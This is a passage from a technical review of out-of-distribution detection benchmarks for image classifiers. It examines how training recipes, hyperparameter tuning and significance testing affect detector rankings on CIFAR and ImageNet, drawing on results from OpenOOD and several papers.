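The control is incomplete because Zhang and colleagues kept each method's official implementation and settings wherever they could. Some of the resulting networks classify much worse than the plain network.

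| Method | Dataset | ID accuracy | Plain training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | CIFAR-100 | 61.60% | 77.25% |
| ARPL | CIFAR-100 | 70.70% | 77.25% |
| UDG | CIFAR-100 | 71.54% | 77.25% |
| UDG | ImageNet-200 | 68.11% | 86.37% |

UDG, which trains with outlier data, scores 74.30% on near-OOD data for ImageNet-200, nine points below MSP on the plain network. Its accuracy is also 18 points lower than the plain network's. If UDG's score depends on accuracy as MSP's does, the lower accuracy alone would account for about 4.2 points, nearly half the gap. We can't tell from the table whether UDG's idea hurts detection on ImageNet-200 or whether its settings, which came from other experiments, produced a bad classifier there. On CIFAR-10, where its accuracy is 92.36%, UDG beats MSP on both OOD groups.

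The check isn't possible for CIDER and NPOS. Both train the network without a final classification layer, and their official code doesn't include the steps for measuring accuracy, so Zhang and colleagues leave their accuracy cells empty.

Using the same settings for every method would isolate the effect of the changed loss, but a method that needs a different learning rate or a longer schedule would look worse than it is. The official settings show what a method can do when run as intended, though the results also reflect every other difference from the plain recipe. Both choices are reasonable. Researchers who have the compute can measure both the method's intended performance and the effect of its loss by also training a plain classifier with the new method's schedule, augmentation and batch size. On CIFAR this takes three more runs.

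In this testbed, "same budget" means the same number of passes over the in-distribution training set. The amount of computation can still differ between methods, since outlier exposure, for example, processes additional images at every update.

### Fifty-six recipes for one ResNet-50

The size of the γ terms in practice can be gauged from 56 networks that Krumpl and colleagues collected, which share an architecture (ResNet-50) and training data (ImageNet-1K) but differ in how they were trained. One is the original plain network, with an accuracy of 76.19%. Fifteen come from a series on adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with small changes designed to fool it. Another 22 use various augmentations, seven start from contrastive or self-supervised pretraining, and ten follow newer recipes that combine several techniques to raise accuracy. The last one keeps random convolution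 filters. None of the networks had been optimized for OOD detection.

Krumpl and colleagues used the OpenOOD code to run 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, with eight OOD test sets in four groups. The near and far groups come from OpenOOD, the "extreme" group contains MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the synthetic group contains NINCO's unit-test images. They also retuned every adjustable detector for every network, so settings carried over from an old recipe can't explain a detector's failure on a new one.

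Averaged over detectors and test sets, detection improves with accuracy up to the baseline's 76.19% and then gets slightly worse. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.38 up to the baseline, −0.082 from the baseline upwards, and 0.04 over all the networks. This correlation compares rankings, so 1 means that the more accurate network always detects better, and 0 means that there is no tendency either way.

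The correlation behind the second half of this pattern, −0.082, accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks, so the individual networks are more informative than the trend. Krumpl and colleagues report very small p-values for these correlations, but a correlation of 0.04 can only be that significant with thousands of data points. Each network must have been counted many times, once for every combination of detector and test data, so the points aren't independent.

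| Recipe | ID accuracy | AUROC, mean over detectors and test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, large changes (ℓ₂ size 3) | 62.86% | 79.85% |
| Same series, changes of size zero | 75.90% | 88.90% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 84.65% |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 75.69% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% |

The second row is effectively ordinary training, so it serves as a reference. AugMix and MixUp have nearly the same accuracy, but their mean AUROCs differ by 5.6 points. The two timm recipes differ by only 0.01 points in accuracy but by nine points in AUROC. Above the baseline, then, AUROC depends much more on which techniques raised the accuracy than on the accuracy itself.

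Adversarially trained networks make up much of the half where detection rises with accuracy. Stronger adversarial training lowers both, but this doesn't show that every other cause of low accuracy also lowers detection.

Wrong training labels can also lower accuracy. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund studied them in *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), on a small-scale benchmark closer in size to the ResNet-18 testbed. According to Krumpl and colleagues, they too found that accuracy and detection performance are correlated, and that the correlation came almost entirely from the correctly classified ID images. They suggested that detectors may largely be separating those images from OOD images while failing to distinguish the classifier's mistakes from unknown classes. Their experiments also varied the ID dataset and the architecture, either of which could contribute to the correlation.

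Krumpl and colleagues tested this suggestion on their own networks and found it only partly right. Detectors do worse on misclassified images, by about ten points on average. But A_right and A_wrong have a correlation of 0.87 across recipes, and on the baseline network all 21 detectors beat guessing even when the only ID images are ones the classifier got wrong. The detectors therefore still have some ability to recognize unknown classes after the effect of mistakes is removed.

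### How much of a detector's lead belongs to the recipe

An analysis of variance splits the variation in AUROC into parts that correspond to the terms of the formula, with the OOD group as a further factor. Krumpl and colleagues report these shares:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| OOD group (near, far, extreme or synthetic) | 34.22% |
| Interaction of network and detector (γ) | 21.05% |
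| Network, meaning its recipe (α) | 9.69% |
| Detector (β) | 7.08% |
| Interactions that involve the OOD group | 17.35% |
| Residual | 10.62% |

On a single recipe, the OOD group and α affect all detectors alike, so the differences between detectors' averages over the four groups come from β and γ, whose shares are 7.08% and 21.05%. By this arithmetic, about a quarter of the variation between detectors on a typical network in the collection reflects how good they are in general, and the rest depends on the match between detector and recipe.

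The exact fraction shouldn't be carried over to other settings. A collection with fewer adversarial networks and fewer heavily regularized ones would probably give a smaller interaction. Removing the near-OOD group from the test data raises the interaction's share to about a third, because nearly all detectors perform poorly on near-OOD images and have less room to differ. Removing the far-OOD group instead lowers the share to 16.51%.

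ReAct, ASH and SCALE (a relative of ASH that rescales features without setting any to zero) reach their best or nearly best results on the plain baseline. Krumpl and colleagues take this as a sign of over-specialization, since researchers probably developed these detectors on such networks. That is plausible, but a specialized detector can still be a good choice. SCALE has the best average rank over all 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21, ahead of GRAM's 6.54, although their confidence intervals overlap. GRAM is steadier, and its average AUROC over the recipes is only 1.74 points below its baseline result. fDBD, a detector based on distances to the classifier's decision boundaries, loses 2.17 points on average.

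### What MixUp and CutMix do to logits and features

MixUp trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=m\,x_1+(1-m)\,x_2,\qquad \tilde y=m\,y_1+(1-m)\,y_2$$

where m is a random number between 0 and 1. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and sets the label proportions by area.

Under plain cross-entropy, the loss −log p_y keeps falling as the logit of the true class rises further above the others. With a blended label, the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the logits. For an image that is 70% dog and 30% truck, the loss is lowest when the two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, which means a logit gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the true class to all classes, also makes the best gap finite. With 1,000 classes and the common smoothing value of 0.1, the best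 gap is log 9,001, or about 9.1.

These limits probably explain much of what Krumpl and colleagues observed. They compared the baseline with MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2, which combines the first two with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and averaging the weights over time. From each recipe to the next, the features spread less and the feature vectors get shorter. In TorchVision 2, the share of near-zero features is more than a hundred times the baseline's, and the maximum logits fall in a narrower range, where ID and OOD images overlap more.

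Detection gets worse because of the overlap, not because the features are shorter. If every feature shrank by the same factor, the ranking of images, and so the AUROC, would hardly change. The table shows the effect of the overlap on FPR@95 (lower is better), with iNaturalist as the OOD data.

| Recipe | ID accuracy | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.19% | 30.62% | 16.75% |
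| MixUp | 77.55% | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 77.52% | 88.55% |

Both detectors get much worse, but ReAct keeps a lead of 12 to 17 points through the first three recipes. Testing either MixUp or CutMix would therefore give the same ranking as the baseline. With TorchVision 2, ReAct falls 11 points behind. ReAct relies on average feature activations being nearly constant for ID images and lower and more variable for OOD images, and this pattern fades as the regularization gets stronger.

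KNN, RMDS and GRAM, which use distances or broader statistics of the features, are more robust. Krumpl and colleagues saw the same division in a preliminary test on four Vision Transformers.

Augmentation does not always hurt detection. AugMix distorts images but leaves their labels unchanged, and it has the highest mean AUROC in the selection above. Zhang and colleagues also found that several augmentations help detection. RegMixup, which adds blended images to ordinary training instead of replacing the originals, scores 88.14% in the 56-network study, four points above MixUp. This suggests that training partly on unblended images with single-class labels protects detection, though the networks also differ in other ways.

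### Evidence from smaller networks

The 56 networks are all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1K, so they are only indirect evidence about a ResNet-18 on CIFAR. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) worked at a smaller scale, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 relabeled with its 20 broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet as ID data. Their main convolutional network was VGG-13, an older design without residual connections, which they trained from scratch with five seeds.

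The experiments used three training methods and compared 22 detectors. The first method is ordinary cross-entropy with an added head that estimates confidence. The second, from DeVries and Taylor, mixes the true label into the network's prediction when its estimated confidence is low. The third, Deep Gamblers, lets the network assign some probability to abstaining. The OOD tests used only correctly classified ID images, which removes accuracy's direct contribution to AUROC, described by the formula above.

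The broad pattern was the same for all three. Energy and the maximum logit did best on the nearest OOD datasets, and detectors that use distances or angles in feature space did better on more distant ones. Some of the best detectors changed, however. With Deep Gamblers, for example, the Mahalanobis distance joined the best group on distant data. For a Vision Transformer that was pretrained and then fine-tuned, the best detectors were different, and most of the top ones measure the error in reconstructing a feature vector from a few main directions of the feature space.

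So moderate changes to the loss left most of the ranking in place on a small network. But none of the three methods blends labels as MixUp does, so this result doesn't contradict the ImageNet findings. The choice of OOD data also limits the result. The six datasets the paper lists show scenes, house numbers and textures, which OpenOOD would count as far-OOD for CIFAR. One of them is a resized LSUN set, a kind of dataset that OpenOOD v1.5 leaves out because of artifacts.

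Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also examined whether a network's degree of neural collapse predicts which detectors will do well on it. Neural collapse is the tendency of well-trained classifiers to gather the features of each class tightly around their mean, spread the class means out evenly, and align the last layer's weights with those means. The researchers used eight numbers to describe how far each network had collapsed. Networks with similar numbers tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70 depending on the type of network and training. The link remained after the researchers controlled for differences in ID performance.

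The researchers then fitted a predictor on the VGG-13 networks and used it to choose detectors for ResNet-18s that were not in the fitting data. The predictor narrows the 22 detectors to a shortlist of about eight without using OOD images from the new network. The researchers measured the gap in AUGRC between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one overall. AUGRC measures the risk of accepting a misclassified or unknown input over all thresholds, and lower is better.

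| OOD data | Predictor's shortlist | Random shortlist of the same size | Always CTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

CTM, a detector that compares features with class averages, was the strongest single choice. The main result is a 55% to 80% reduction compared with always using CTM, but that comparison allows the predictor about eight attempts and CTM only one. Compared with a random shortlist of the same size, the reduction is about 36% on near and mid data and 65% on far data. This is a real gain, but a user still has to pick one detector from the shortlist. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist did about as well as the predictor. Measuring the features is therefore a promising way to choose detectors for small convolutional networks, but it can't yet replace testing detectors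 on other models.

### What testing on several recipes would cost

Krumpl and colleagues say that benchmarks should test detectors on networks trained with many different recipes. For post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K, this takes little compute because trained networks already exist. Their whole study ran on one workstation with two consumer graphics cards.

The released networks in the ResNet-18 testbed were all trained with plain cross-entropy. Adding five other recipes with three seeds each would take 15 training runs. By the earlier estimates, all 15 runs on CIFAR-10 would take slightly less computation than a single run on ImageNet-200. On ImageNet-200, they would take about as much as 1.3 full trainings of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. Recipes with longer schedules would need more, such as the AugMix network in the 56-network study, which trained for 180 epochs.

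Testing a new post-hoc detector on networks from plain training, one recipe that blends labels and one augmentation that leaves them unchanged would expose the kind of dependence on training recipe that ReAct shows, without requiring 56 networks. Separate results for each recipe are more useful than one average, because an average depends on which recipes are included, and few users need a detector that works on fifteen adversarially trained networks.

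Training methods are harder to test this way. Each added recipe requires retraining both the new method and its baseline, and it isn't always obvious how to combine a method with a recipe. For example, it isn't clear how a method that changes the loss for single-class labels should treat an image that is 70% dog and 30% truck. For training methods, comparing against a plain classifier trained with the same settings is more urgent than adding recipes.

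There is also a case for leaving the testbed as it is. A user whose network comes from plain training wants a detector that suits plain training, so the γ term is part of what that user wants. Krumpl and colleagues say that the top detectors on established benchmarks usually remain reliable for plain networks, and they recommend detectors such as KNN, GRAM and RMDS for networks trained with strong regularization.

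Results from the three released CIFAR-10 networks can therefore show that one detector beats another on ResNet-18s trained with plain cross-entropy, for the OOD datasets tested. Showing that its scoring rule is better in general requires testing it on networks trained with other recipes. The standard deviation over three seeds, which is 0.07 points for the maximum logit on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, measures variation between training runs that use the same recipe and doesn't include the effect of changing the recipe.

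Poor results have the same limit. ASH scores 75.27% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, almost 13 points below MSP. That is a good reason not to use ASH on these networks, but it doesn't show how ASH would do on a network with different features.

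## Tuning detectors and reporting a result

ASH's 75.27% on CIFAR-10 is its score at one pruning rate. Many detectors have a setting like this, and someone has to choose its value before the test. Zhang and colleagues try several values on validation images and use the one with the highest AUROC for the final test.

### From a network to a table entry

KNN's setting is k, and the score is the distance to the kth nearest training image, where k could be 1, 10 or 100. The procedure for one of the released CIFAR-10 networks is as follows.

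1. Run the network over the training, validation and test images, and save each image's logits and 512 penultimate features.
2. Fit whatever the detector needs on the ID training images. For KNN, this only means storing their scaled feature vectors.
3. For every candidate k, score the 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD validation images and compute the AUROC.
4. Keep the k with the highest AUROC and change nothing from here on.
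5. Score the ID test images and every OOD test set, and compute one AUROC per OOD dataset.
6. Average the two near-OOD values and, separately, the four far-OOD values.

Repeating this on the other two networks gives three near-OOD and three far-OOD averages. The published table shows their means and standard deviations.

Saving the training features takes about 100 megabytes, and a new detector based on logits or penultimate features then needs no further runs of the network. ODIN and GRAM do need further runs, because ODIN alters the input image and GRAM also uses the intermediate layers.

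In the code, the candidate hyperparameter values form a "sweep list". According to OpenOOD's README, the automatic search is off by default, so a detector uses a preset value unless the researcher turns the search on. Tuning a new detector while leaving the others on their presets gives the new one an advantage that would not be visible in a results table.

Suppose the candidate values of k for KNN are 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 (the actual values are in the repository's configuration files). The search takes little compute, since finding the 1,000 nearest neighbours once also gives the distance for every smaller k. But a k that works well on one dataset may not suit another. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the 1,000th neighbour of a dog can still be a dog. CIFAR-100 has only 500 per class, so at least half of an image's 1,000 nearest neighbours must come from other classes.

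With only 1,000 in-distribution and 1,000 out-of-distribution images in the validation set, an AUROC of about 90% has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points. Comparisons between two values of k are somewhat more precise because both are evaluated on the same images, but a lead of 0.1 points on the validation set is still no reason to prefer one.

A search also can't find a value that is missing from its list. ODIN with a temperature of 1 and no change to the image is the same as MSP, so a well-chosen setting from a list that includes this one could not score far below MSP. Yet the tuned ODIN is five points below MSP on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. Either the list left that setting out or a worse one scored higher on the validation images.

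### What the validation images give away

The OOD validation images come from the same source as one of the test sets, but from different classes. A setting that makes the detector sensitive to that source's photographic style or resizing will score well in validation and again on that test set. For CIFAR, the source is Tiny ImageNet, which makes up half of the near-OOD average. For the ImageNet benchmarks, it is OpenImage-O, which makes up a third of the far-OOD average.

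On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, if tuning raises a detector's AUROC on Tiny ImageNet but leaves it unchanged on CIFAR-100, the detector has probably learned something about the source of the validation images.

Abrahao trained CIFAR-100 networks with outlier exposure and reported results on the two near-OOD datasets separately, which gives an idea of how strong the effect of a shared source can be. The first row uses the benchmark's permitted outlier data, which come from ImageNet, as Tiny ImageNet does.

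| Outlier data | AUROC on Tiny ImageNet | AUROC on CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIN-597 | 99.92% | 77.38% | 88.65% |
| Places365 | 95.20% | 75.05% | 85.13% |

Abrahao concludes that the shared source inflates the average by about 11 points, the gap between 88.65% and the CIFAR-10 score. That seems too high, because switching to outliers from a different source lowers the average by only 3.5 points. The Places365 network still does very well on Tiny ImageNet, possibly because both datasets consist of larger images shrunk to 32 pixels, whereas CIFAR images come at that size. If so, Places365 isn't a clean control either.

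Outlier exposure adjusts 11 million weights, whereas a search over five values of k sets only one number. That number can carry at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information about the validation images, so the leak should be much smaller for most post-hoc detectors than in the table.

A more serious problem for post-hoc detectors may be that the validation images represent only one kind of OOD data. The bounding-box detector of Yahiaoui and colleagues can monitor the penultimate features alone or include earlier convolutional layers as well. On CIFAR-100, this choice improves detection for one of the two OOD groups and worsens it for the other.

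| Layers monitored | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate features only | 79.62% | 83.48% |
| Plus the last convolutional layer | 77.73% | 84.74% |
| Plus the last two | 77.45% | 88.03% |
| Plus the last three | 77.05% | 90.01% |
| Plus the last four | 76.21% | 89.91% |

Tuning on Tiny ImageNet photographs would probably select the first row and lose 6.5 points on far-OOD data. Tuning on house numbers would probably add three layers. On the ImageNet benchmarks, tuning may instead favor far-OOD performance, since their validation images come from a far-OOD dataset. A tuned score therefore depends partly on the kind of unknown image the benchmark's designers chose for validation.

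### Tuning without OOD images

The alternative is to set every hyperparameter from ID data or by a fixed rule. Temperature scaling already uses ID data, choosing the temperature that minimizes cross-entropy loss on held-out ID images.

Yahiaoui and colleagues did not use the OOD validation images. Their detector sorts each class's training images into clusters, and they set the number of clusters to the square root of the number of images, which gives 70 clusters for 5,000 images. They say they didn't search for better settings because the settings hardly affect performance.

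Their own experiments only partly support this. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, the AUROC ranges from 72.06% to 79.62% depending on which measurements the detector monitors. They also ran these experiments on the benchmark's test datasets, so choosing defaults based on the results would have meant tuning on the test data. Several alternatives score higher than the defaults in at least one column, which is evidence against deliberate selection. Still, the detector uses two convolutional layers on CIFAR and one on ImageNet, and the paper doesn't explain this difference where it introduces it.

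A fixed rule is most convincing if its author sets it before seeing any OOD scores and applies it to every dataset. If that isn't possible, the author can run the detector at every value on the list and publish all the results, so readers can see how much they depend on the value chosen.

### Reading small differences

Temperature scaling scores 88.09 ± 0.31 on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, and MSP scores 88.03 ± 0.25. The difference of 0.06 points is much smaller than either standard deviation, but that doesn't rule out a consistent difference, because both detectors ran on the same three networks. If one network is bad for both, its low scores widen both standard deviations but don't change the difference between the detectors.

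The right comparison takes the difference on each network, and then the mean d̄ and standard deviation s_d of those differences:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{3}}$$

With three pairs, a two-sided test at the 5% level requires t to be above 4.30 or below −4.30, so the mean difference has to be at least about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences, in either direction.

Zhang and colleagues don't give the scores for each run in their paper, but the summary figures restrict what s_d can be. For two detectors with standard deviations s₁ and s₂,

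$$|s_1-s_2|\;\le\; s_d\;\le\; s_1+s_2$$

The lower limit applies when the two detectors' results are perfectly correlated across runs. The invented runs below reach this limit and match the published means and standard deviations.

| Network | MSP | Temperature scaling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.78% | 87.78% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 88.03% | 88.09% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 88.28% | 88.40% | 0.12 |

The differences have a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.06, so t is 1.7. Even with the rounding most favourable to temperature scaling, t would be at most about 2.4, so no set of runs consistent with these figures would show a significant difference on CIFAR-10.

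The same limits lead to the opposite conclusion for the larger datasets. On ImageNet-200, temperature scaling leads by 83.69 ± 0.04 to 83.34 ± 0.06. Even with the least favourable rounding and a standard deviation that divides by three instead of two (the default in NumPy, a common numerical library), t is about 4.4. On CIFAR-100 it is at least 4.6. The gains are only 0.35 points on ImageNet-200 and 0.63 on CIFAR-100, but they are consistent across the networks.

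Sometimes the summary isn't enough. Energy and the maximum logit are also 0.06 points apart on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, with standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.47. Their t could be 0.1 or above 10, and only the individual runs can tell which. (A difference of 0.06 points would be of no practical use in either case.)

Three networks give any significance test little data. The t-test assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and three differences are too few to verify this. Counting wins doesn't solve the problem, because a detector that is no better or worse than MSP still has a one-in-four chance of winning or losing on all three networks. Someone who compares 19 such detectors with MSP at the 5% level should also expect about one to appear significantly different by chance.

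Each training method produces its own networks, so its runs have no natural pairing with the baseline's. In a two-sample t-test with three runs on each side, a difference is significant at the 5% level if t exceeds about 2.78. Comparing LogitNorm's 92.33 ± 0.08 with MSP's 88.03 ± 0.25 gives a t of 28. VOS, at 87.70 ± 0.48, leads energy on the plain network by only 0.12 points, which gives a t of 0.3.

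OpenGAN's far-OOD score on CIFAR-10 is 54.61 ± 15.51 over three runs, so the best and worst runs must differ by at least 27 points. A 95% confidence interval for the mean goes from about 16% to 93%, so we can't tell from these runs whether OpenGAN is better than guessing. Some of the spread may come from the generative network that OpenGAN trains on top of each classifier, rather than from the classifiers. Training several of these networks on a single classifier would separate the two sources.

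The ImageNet-1K column has no standard deviations because its results come from a single ResNet-50. ReAct scores 77.38% on near-OOD data in that column, temperature scaling 77.14% and RMDS 76.99%. On ImageNet-200, ReAct's standard deviation between runs is 0.98 points. If ReAct's score varies by a similar amount on ImageNet-1K, it could easily come third with a second ResNet-50. Resampling the test images would estimate the uncertainty due to the choice of images, but not the variation between networks.

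### What group averages hide

In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) report far-OOD results on the OpenOOD benchmark separately for each dataset. Their detector, NAC-UE, records how often ID training images put each neuron into a given state, and treats an image as unfamiliar if it produces rare states. MDSEns is the Mahalanobis variant that combines several layers. Some of the paper's AUROCs follow.

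| Detector and ID dataset | MNIST | SVHN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns, CIFAR-10 | 99.17% | 66.56% | 77.40% | 52.47% | 73.90% |
| GRAM, CIFAR-10 | 72.64% | 91.52% | 62.34% | 60.44% | 71.73% |
| KNN, CIFAR-10 | 94.26% | 92.67% | 93.16% | 91.77% | 92.96% |
| NAC-UE, CIFAR-100 | 93.15% | 92.40% | 89.32% | 73.05% | 86.98% |
| KNN, CIFAR-100 | 82.36% | 84.15% | 83.66% | 79.43% | 82.40% |

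MDSEns averages 73.90%, but it is nearly perfect on handwritten digits and close to chance on scenes. It might suit someone who needs to catch blank or graphic images, but it is a poor choice for someone who expects photographs. KNN has no such weak spot on CIFAR-10.

NAC-UE has the best average on CIFAR-100 of the detectors that Liu and colleagues list, more than four points ahead of KNN, but nine of the twelve other detectors in the table beat it on Places365. The average gives equal weight to all four datasets, so the results on MNIST, SVHN and Textures, which contain digits and surfaces, outweigh the result on Places365, the only dataset with ordinary scenes.

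FPR@95 needs more care than AUROC because it depends on the scores near a single threshold. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and MNIST as OOD data, ReAct's AUROC over three runs is 92.81 ± 3.03, while its FPR@95 is 33.77 ± 18.00. These runs are enough to show that ReAct does fairly well on MNIST, but its false positive rate remains very uncertain.

### A checklist, and three papers measured against it

A result on this testbed is much easier to judge if the paper reports the following:

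- which error FPR@95 stands for, that is, ID images flagged or OOD images accepted;
- which images guided the choice of settings, which values the author tried and which one won;
- how many networks the result covers, with the score for each;
- ID accuracy, including for detectors that edit features if the edited features also decide the class;
- AUROC for every OOD dataset beside the group averages;
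- time per image and the memory for stored features, with the hardware and batch size.

The fourth item is easy to overlook for post-hoc detectors. Liu and colleagues point out that clipping features, as ReAct does, can lower classification accuracy. A system can avoid this loss by computing the class from the original features and the OOD score from the clipped ones, but this requires a second pass through the later layers. For timing, the procedure used by Zhang and colleagues can be reused. They process batches of 200 ImageNet images on one graphics card, exclude data loading, discard a first dry run and average the next five runs.

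Two of the three papers to test, Abrahao's GEODE and the bounding-box detector, were introduced earlier. The third, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025), proposes a post-hoc detector that measures how far an image's features would have to move for the classifier to choose another class. A short distance suggests that the image is out of distribution. The table covers the main text of each paper.

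| | Abrahao | Yahiaoui and colleagues | Stoica and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of FPR@95 | not stated | not stated | OOD images accepted |
| Tuning data | not stated | no OOD validation images | not stated |
| Spread between runs | for some results | in the ablations only | none |
| ID accuracy | not given for GEODE | unchanged | unchanged |
| Scores per dataset | in the appendix | in the appendix | yes |
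| Inference cost | standard scores, no extra cost | in the appendix | yes |

Stoica and colleagues do best on the last two rows. They report that their detector takes 8.74 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-100, compared with about 0.53 for fDBD, which is built on a similar idea. Measuring the distance to only 50 of the classes roughly halves the time and hardly changes the error.

Their FPR@95 is harder to interpret. They define it as the share of OOD images accepted, but they took the competing detectors' results from the OpenOOD code, in which OOD images are the positive class. Their figure for ODIN on SVHN, 68.54%, is nearly the same as the 68.61% in Liu and colleagues, who also followed OpenOOD. The competing detectors' numbers are therefore probably the share of ID images flagged as OOD. If the new detector's numbers follow the stated definition, the column contains two different error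 rates.

The paper's headline results also come from two different versions of its detector, chosen after the test. The versions, NICE and NNCE, search for the nearest change of class in different ways. The abstract reports NICE's score of 93.50% for CIFAR-10 but NNCE's score of 97.05% for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, NNCE scores 91.26%, behind KNN, ViM and fDBD. The CIFAR-10 table gives KNN's average as 89.24%, but its four scores average 93.07%, so even NICE leads KNN by 0.43 points rather than 4.26.

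None of this explains the CIFAR-100 result, where the best competitor averages 82.90%. NNCE reaches 99.99% on SVHN, while KNN gets 84.26% using features from the same networks. Stoica and colleagues suggest that distances to more class boundaries make the score more accurate. That may be right, but a gap this large is a reason to check that ID and OOD images were processed identically. Their CIFAR tests also include no near-OOD datasets, so the comparison leaves out the harder half of the benchmark.

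The missing spreads matter for the bounding-box detector's results on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. Its four versions lead KNN by 0.03 to 0.12 points on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10. The basic version has a standard deviation of 0.42 in the ablations, and KNN has one of 0.20 in the benchmark. By the limits above, t for the basic version is at most about 0.3, so its lead is not evidence that it is better. On far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, the same version leads by 5.6 points, and t is at least 9.

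GEODE's results on CIFAR-100 depend on training length. Abrahao trained it for 400 epochs and most of the competing methods for 100, and discloses this difference. Plain training for 400 epochs, which the table also includes, accounts for nearly all of the gain.

| Score | Plain, 100 epochs | Plain, 400 epochs | GEODE, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.25 ± 0.11 | 81.69 ± 0.21 | 81.85 ± 0.14 |
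| Energy | 80.81 ± 0.17 | 82.03 ± 0.28 | 82.25 ± 0.26 |
| KNN | 80.30 ± 0.15 | 81.31 ± 0.18 | 81.37 ± 0.02 |

GEODE leads plain training of the same length by 0.06 to 0.22 points, with t values of about 1 or less. Abrahao calls these margins modest. They agree across the three scores, which Abrahao takes as a sign of a real effect, but all three scores come from the same networks, so they are not independent confirmations.

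On CIFAR-10 the lead looks much larger, 92.30% against 87.58% with the energy score. But the caption gives 200 epochs for all methods, while the plain network's scores match the benchmark's 100-epoch results, so some of the 4.7-point gain may also come from longer training. A row for the plain network trained for 200 epochs would show how much.

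## Do detector rankings hold on full ImageNet models?

Even carefully tuned and fully reported results from the small benchmarks are for a ResNet-18, so they may not show which detector is better for a 1,000-class ImageNet model. A detector that beats another on ImageNet-200 usually also beats it on the larger model, although the order among the leading detectors changes. A lead on CIFAR-10 carries over only somewhat more often than would be expected by chance.

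### Nineteen detectors on both scales

Zhang and colleagues score 19 post-hoc detectors on all four benchmarks, using ResNet-18s on the three small ones and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. A twentieth detector, OpenGAN, has no ImageNet-1K result. The results date from 2023, and the paper was revised in 2024.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a detector's two ranks and n is the number of detectors, then

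$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For near-OOD data, the rankings of the 19 detectors on ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K have a Spearman correlation of 0.83. The squared rank differences add up to 190.5, so the correlation is 1 − 1,143/6,840. KNN moves six places and contributes 36 to that sum, and ASH moves five and contributes 25.

The other figures in the table come from the same kind of arithmetic on the published averages. The paper doesn't report them. Each row compares a small benchmark with ImageNet-1K.

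| Small benchmark | Correlation, near-OOD | Correlation, far-OOD | Near-OOD pairs that swap order | Near-OOD winner on the small benchmark, and its ImageNet-1K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 40% | KNN, 71.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 24% | maximum logit, 76.46% |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 16% | temperature scaling, 77.14% |

The last column shows how much choosing the wrong detector lowers the score. On ImageNet-1K, ASH has the best near-OOD score at 78.17%, and plain MSP gets 76.02%. The ImageNet-200 winner scores one point below ASH, while the CIFAR-10 winner scores seven points below ASH and is also worse than MSP.

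With only 19 detectors, the rough 95% intervals are wide: 0.6 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.83, and −0.2 to 0.65 for the correlation of 0.28. They are probably still too narrow, because they treat the detectors as independent, and some, such as energy and the maximum logit, are nearly the same method.

The 0.83 correlation also depends heavily on the weakest detectors. The bottom five on ImageNet-200 are GradNorm, GRAM, the Mahalanobis score (MDS), its multi-layer variant MDSEns, and RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of the feature map. All but GradNorm also fill the bottom four places on ImageNet-1K, in the same order for near-OOD data. A benchmark could rule these detectors out with a correlation below 0.83. Without the five, the correlation drops to 0.61 for near-OOD data and 0.67 for far-OOD data, and just over a quarter of the pairs of remaining detectors swap order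 between the two datasets on near-OOD data.

The following table gives the near-OOD ranks of eight detectors. KLM compares an image's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class, and DICE drops the less important weights of the last layer.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | 16th | 11th | 6th | 1st |
| ReAct | 9th | 4th | 7th | 2nd |
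| Temperature scaling | 4th | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |
| RMDS | 2nd | 7th | 4th | 4th |
| KLM | 14th | 12th | 10th | 5th |
| MSP | 5th | 5th | 2nd | 7th |
| DICE | 15th | 9th | 8th | 12th |
| KNN | 1st | 6th | 9th | 15th |

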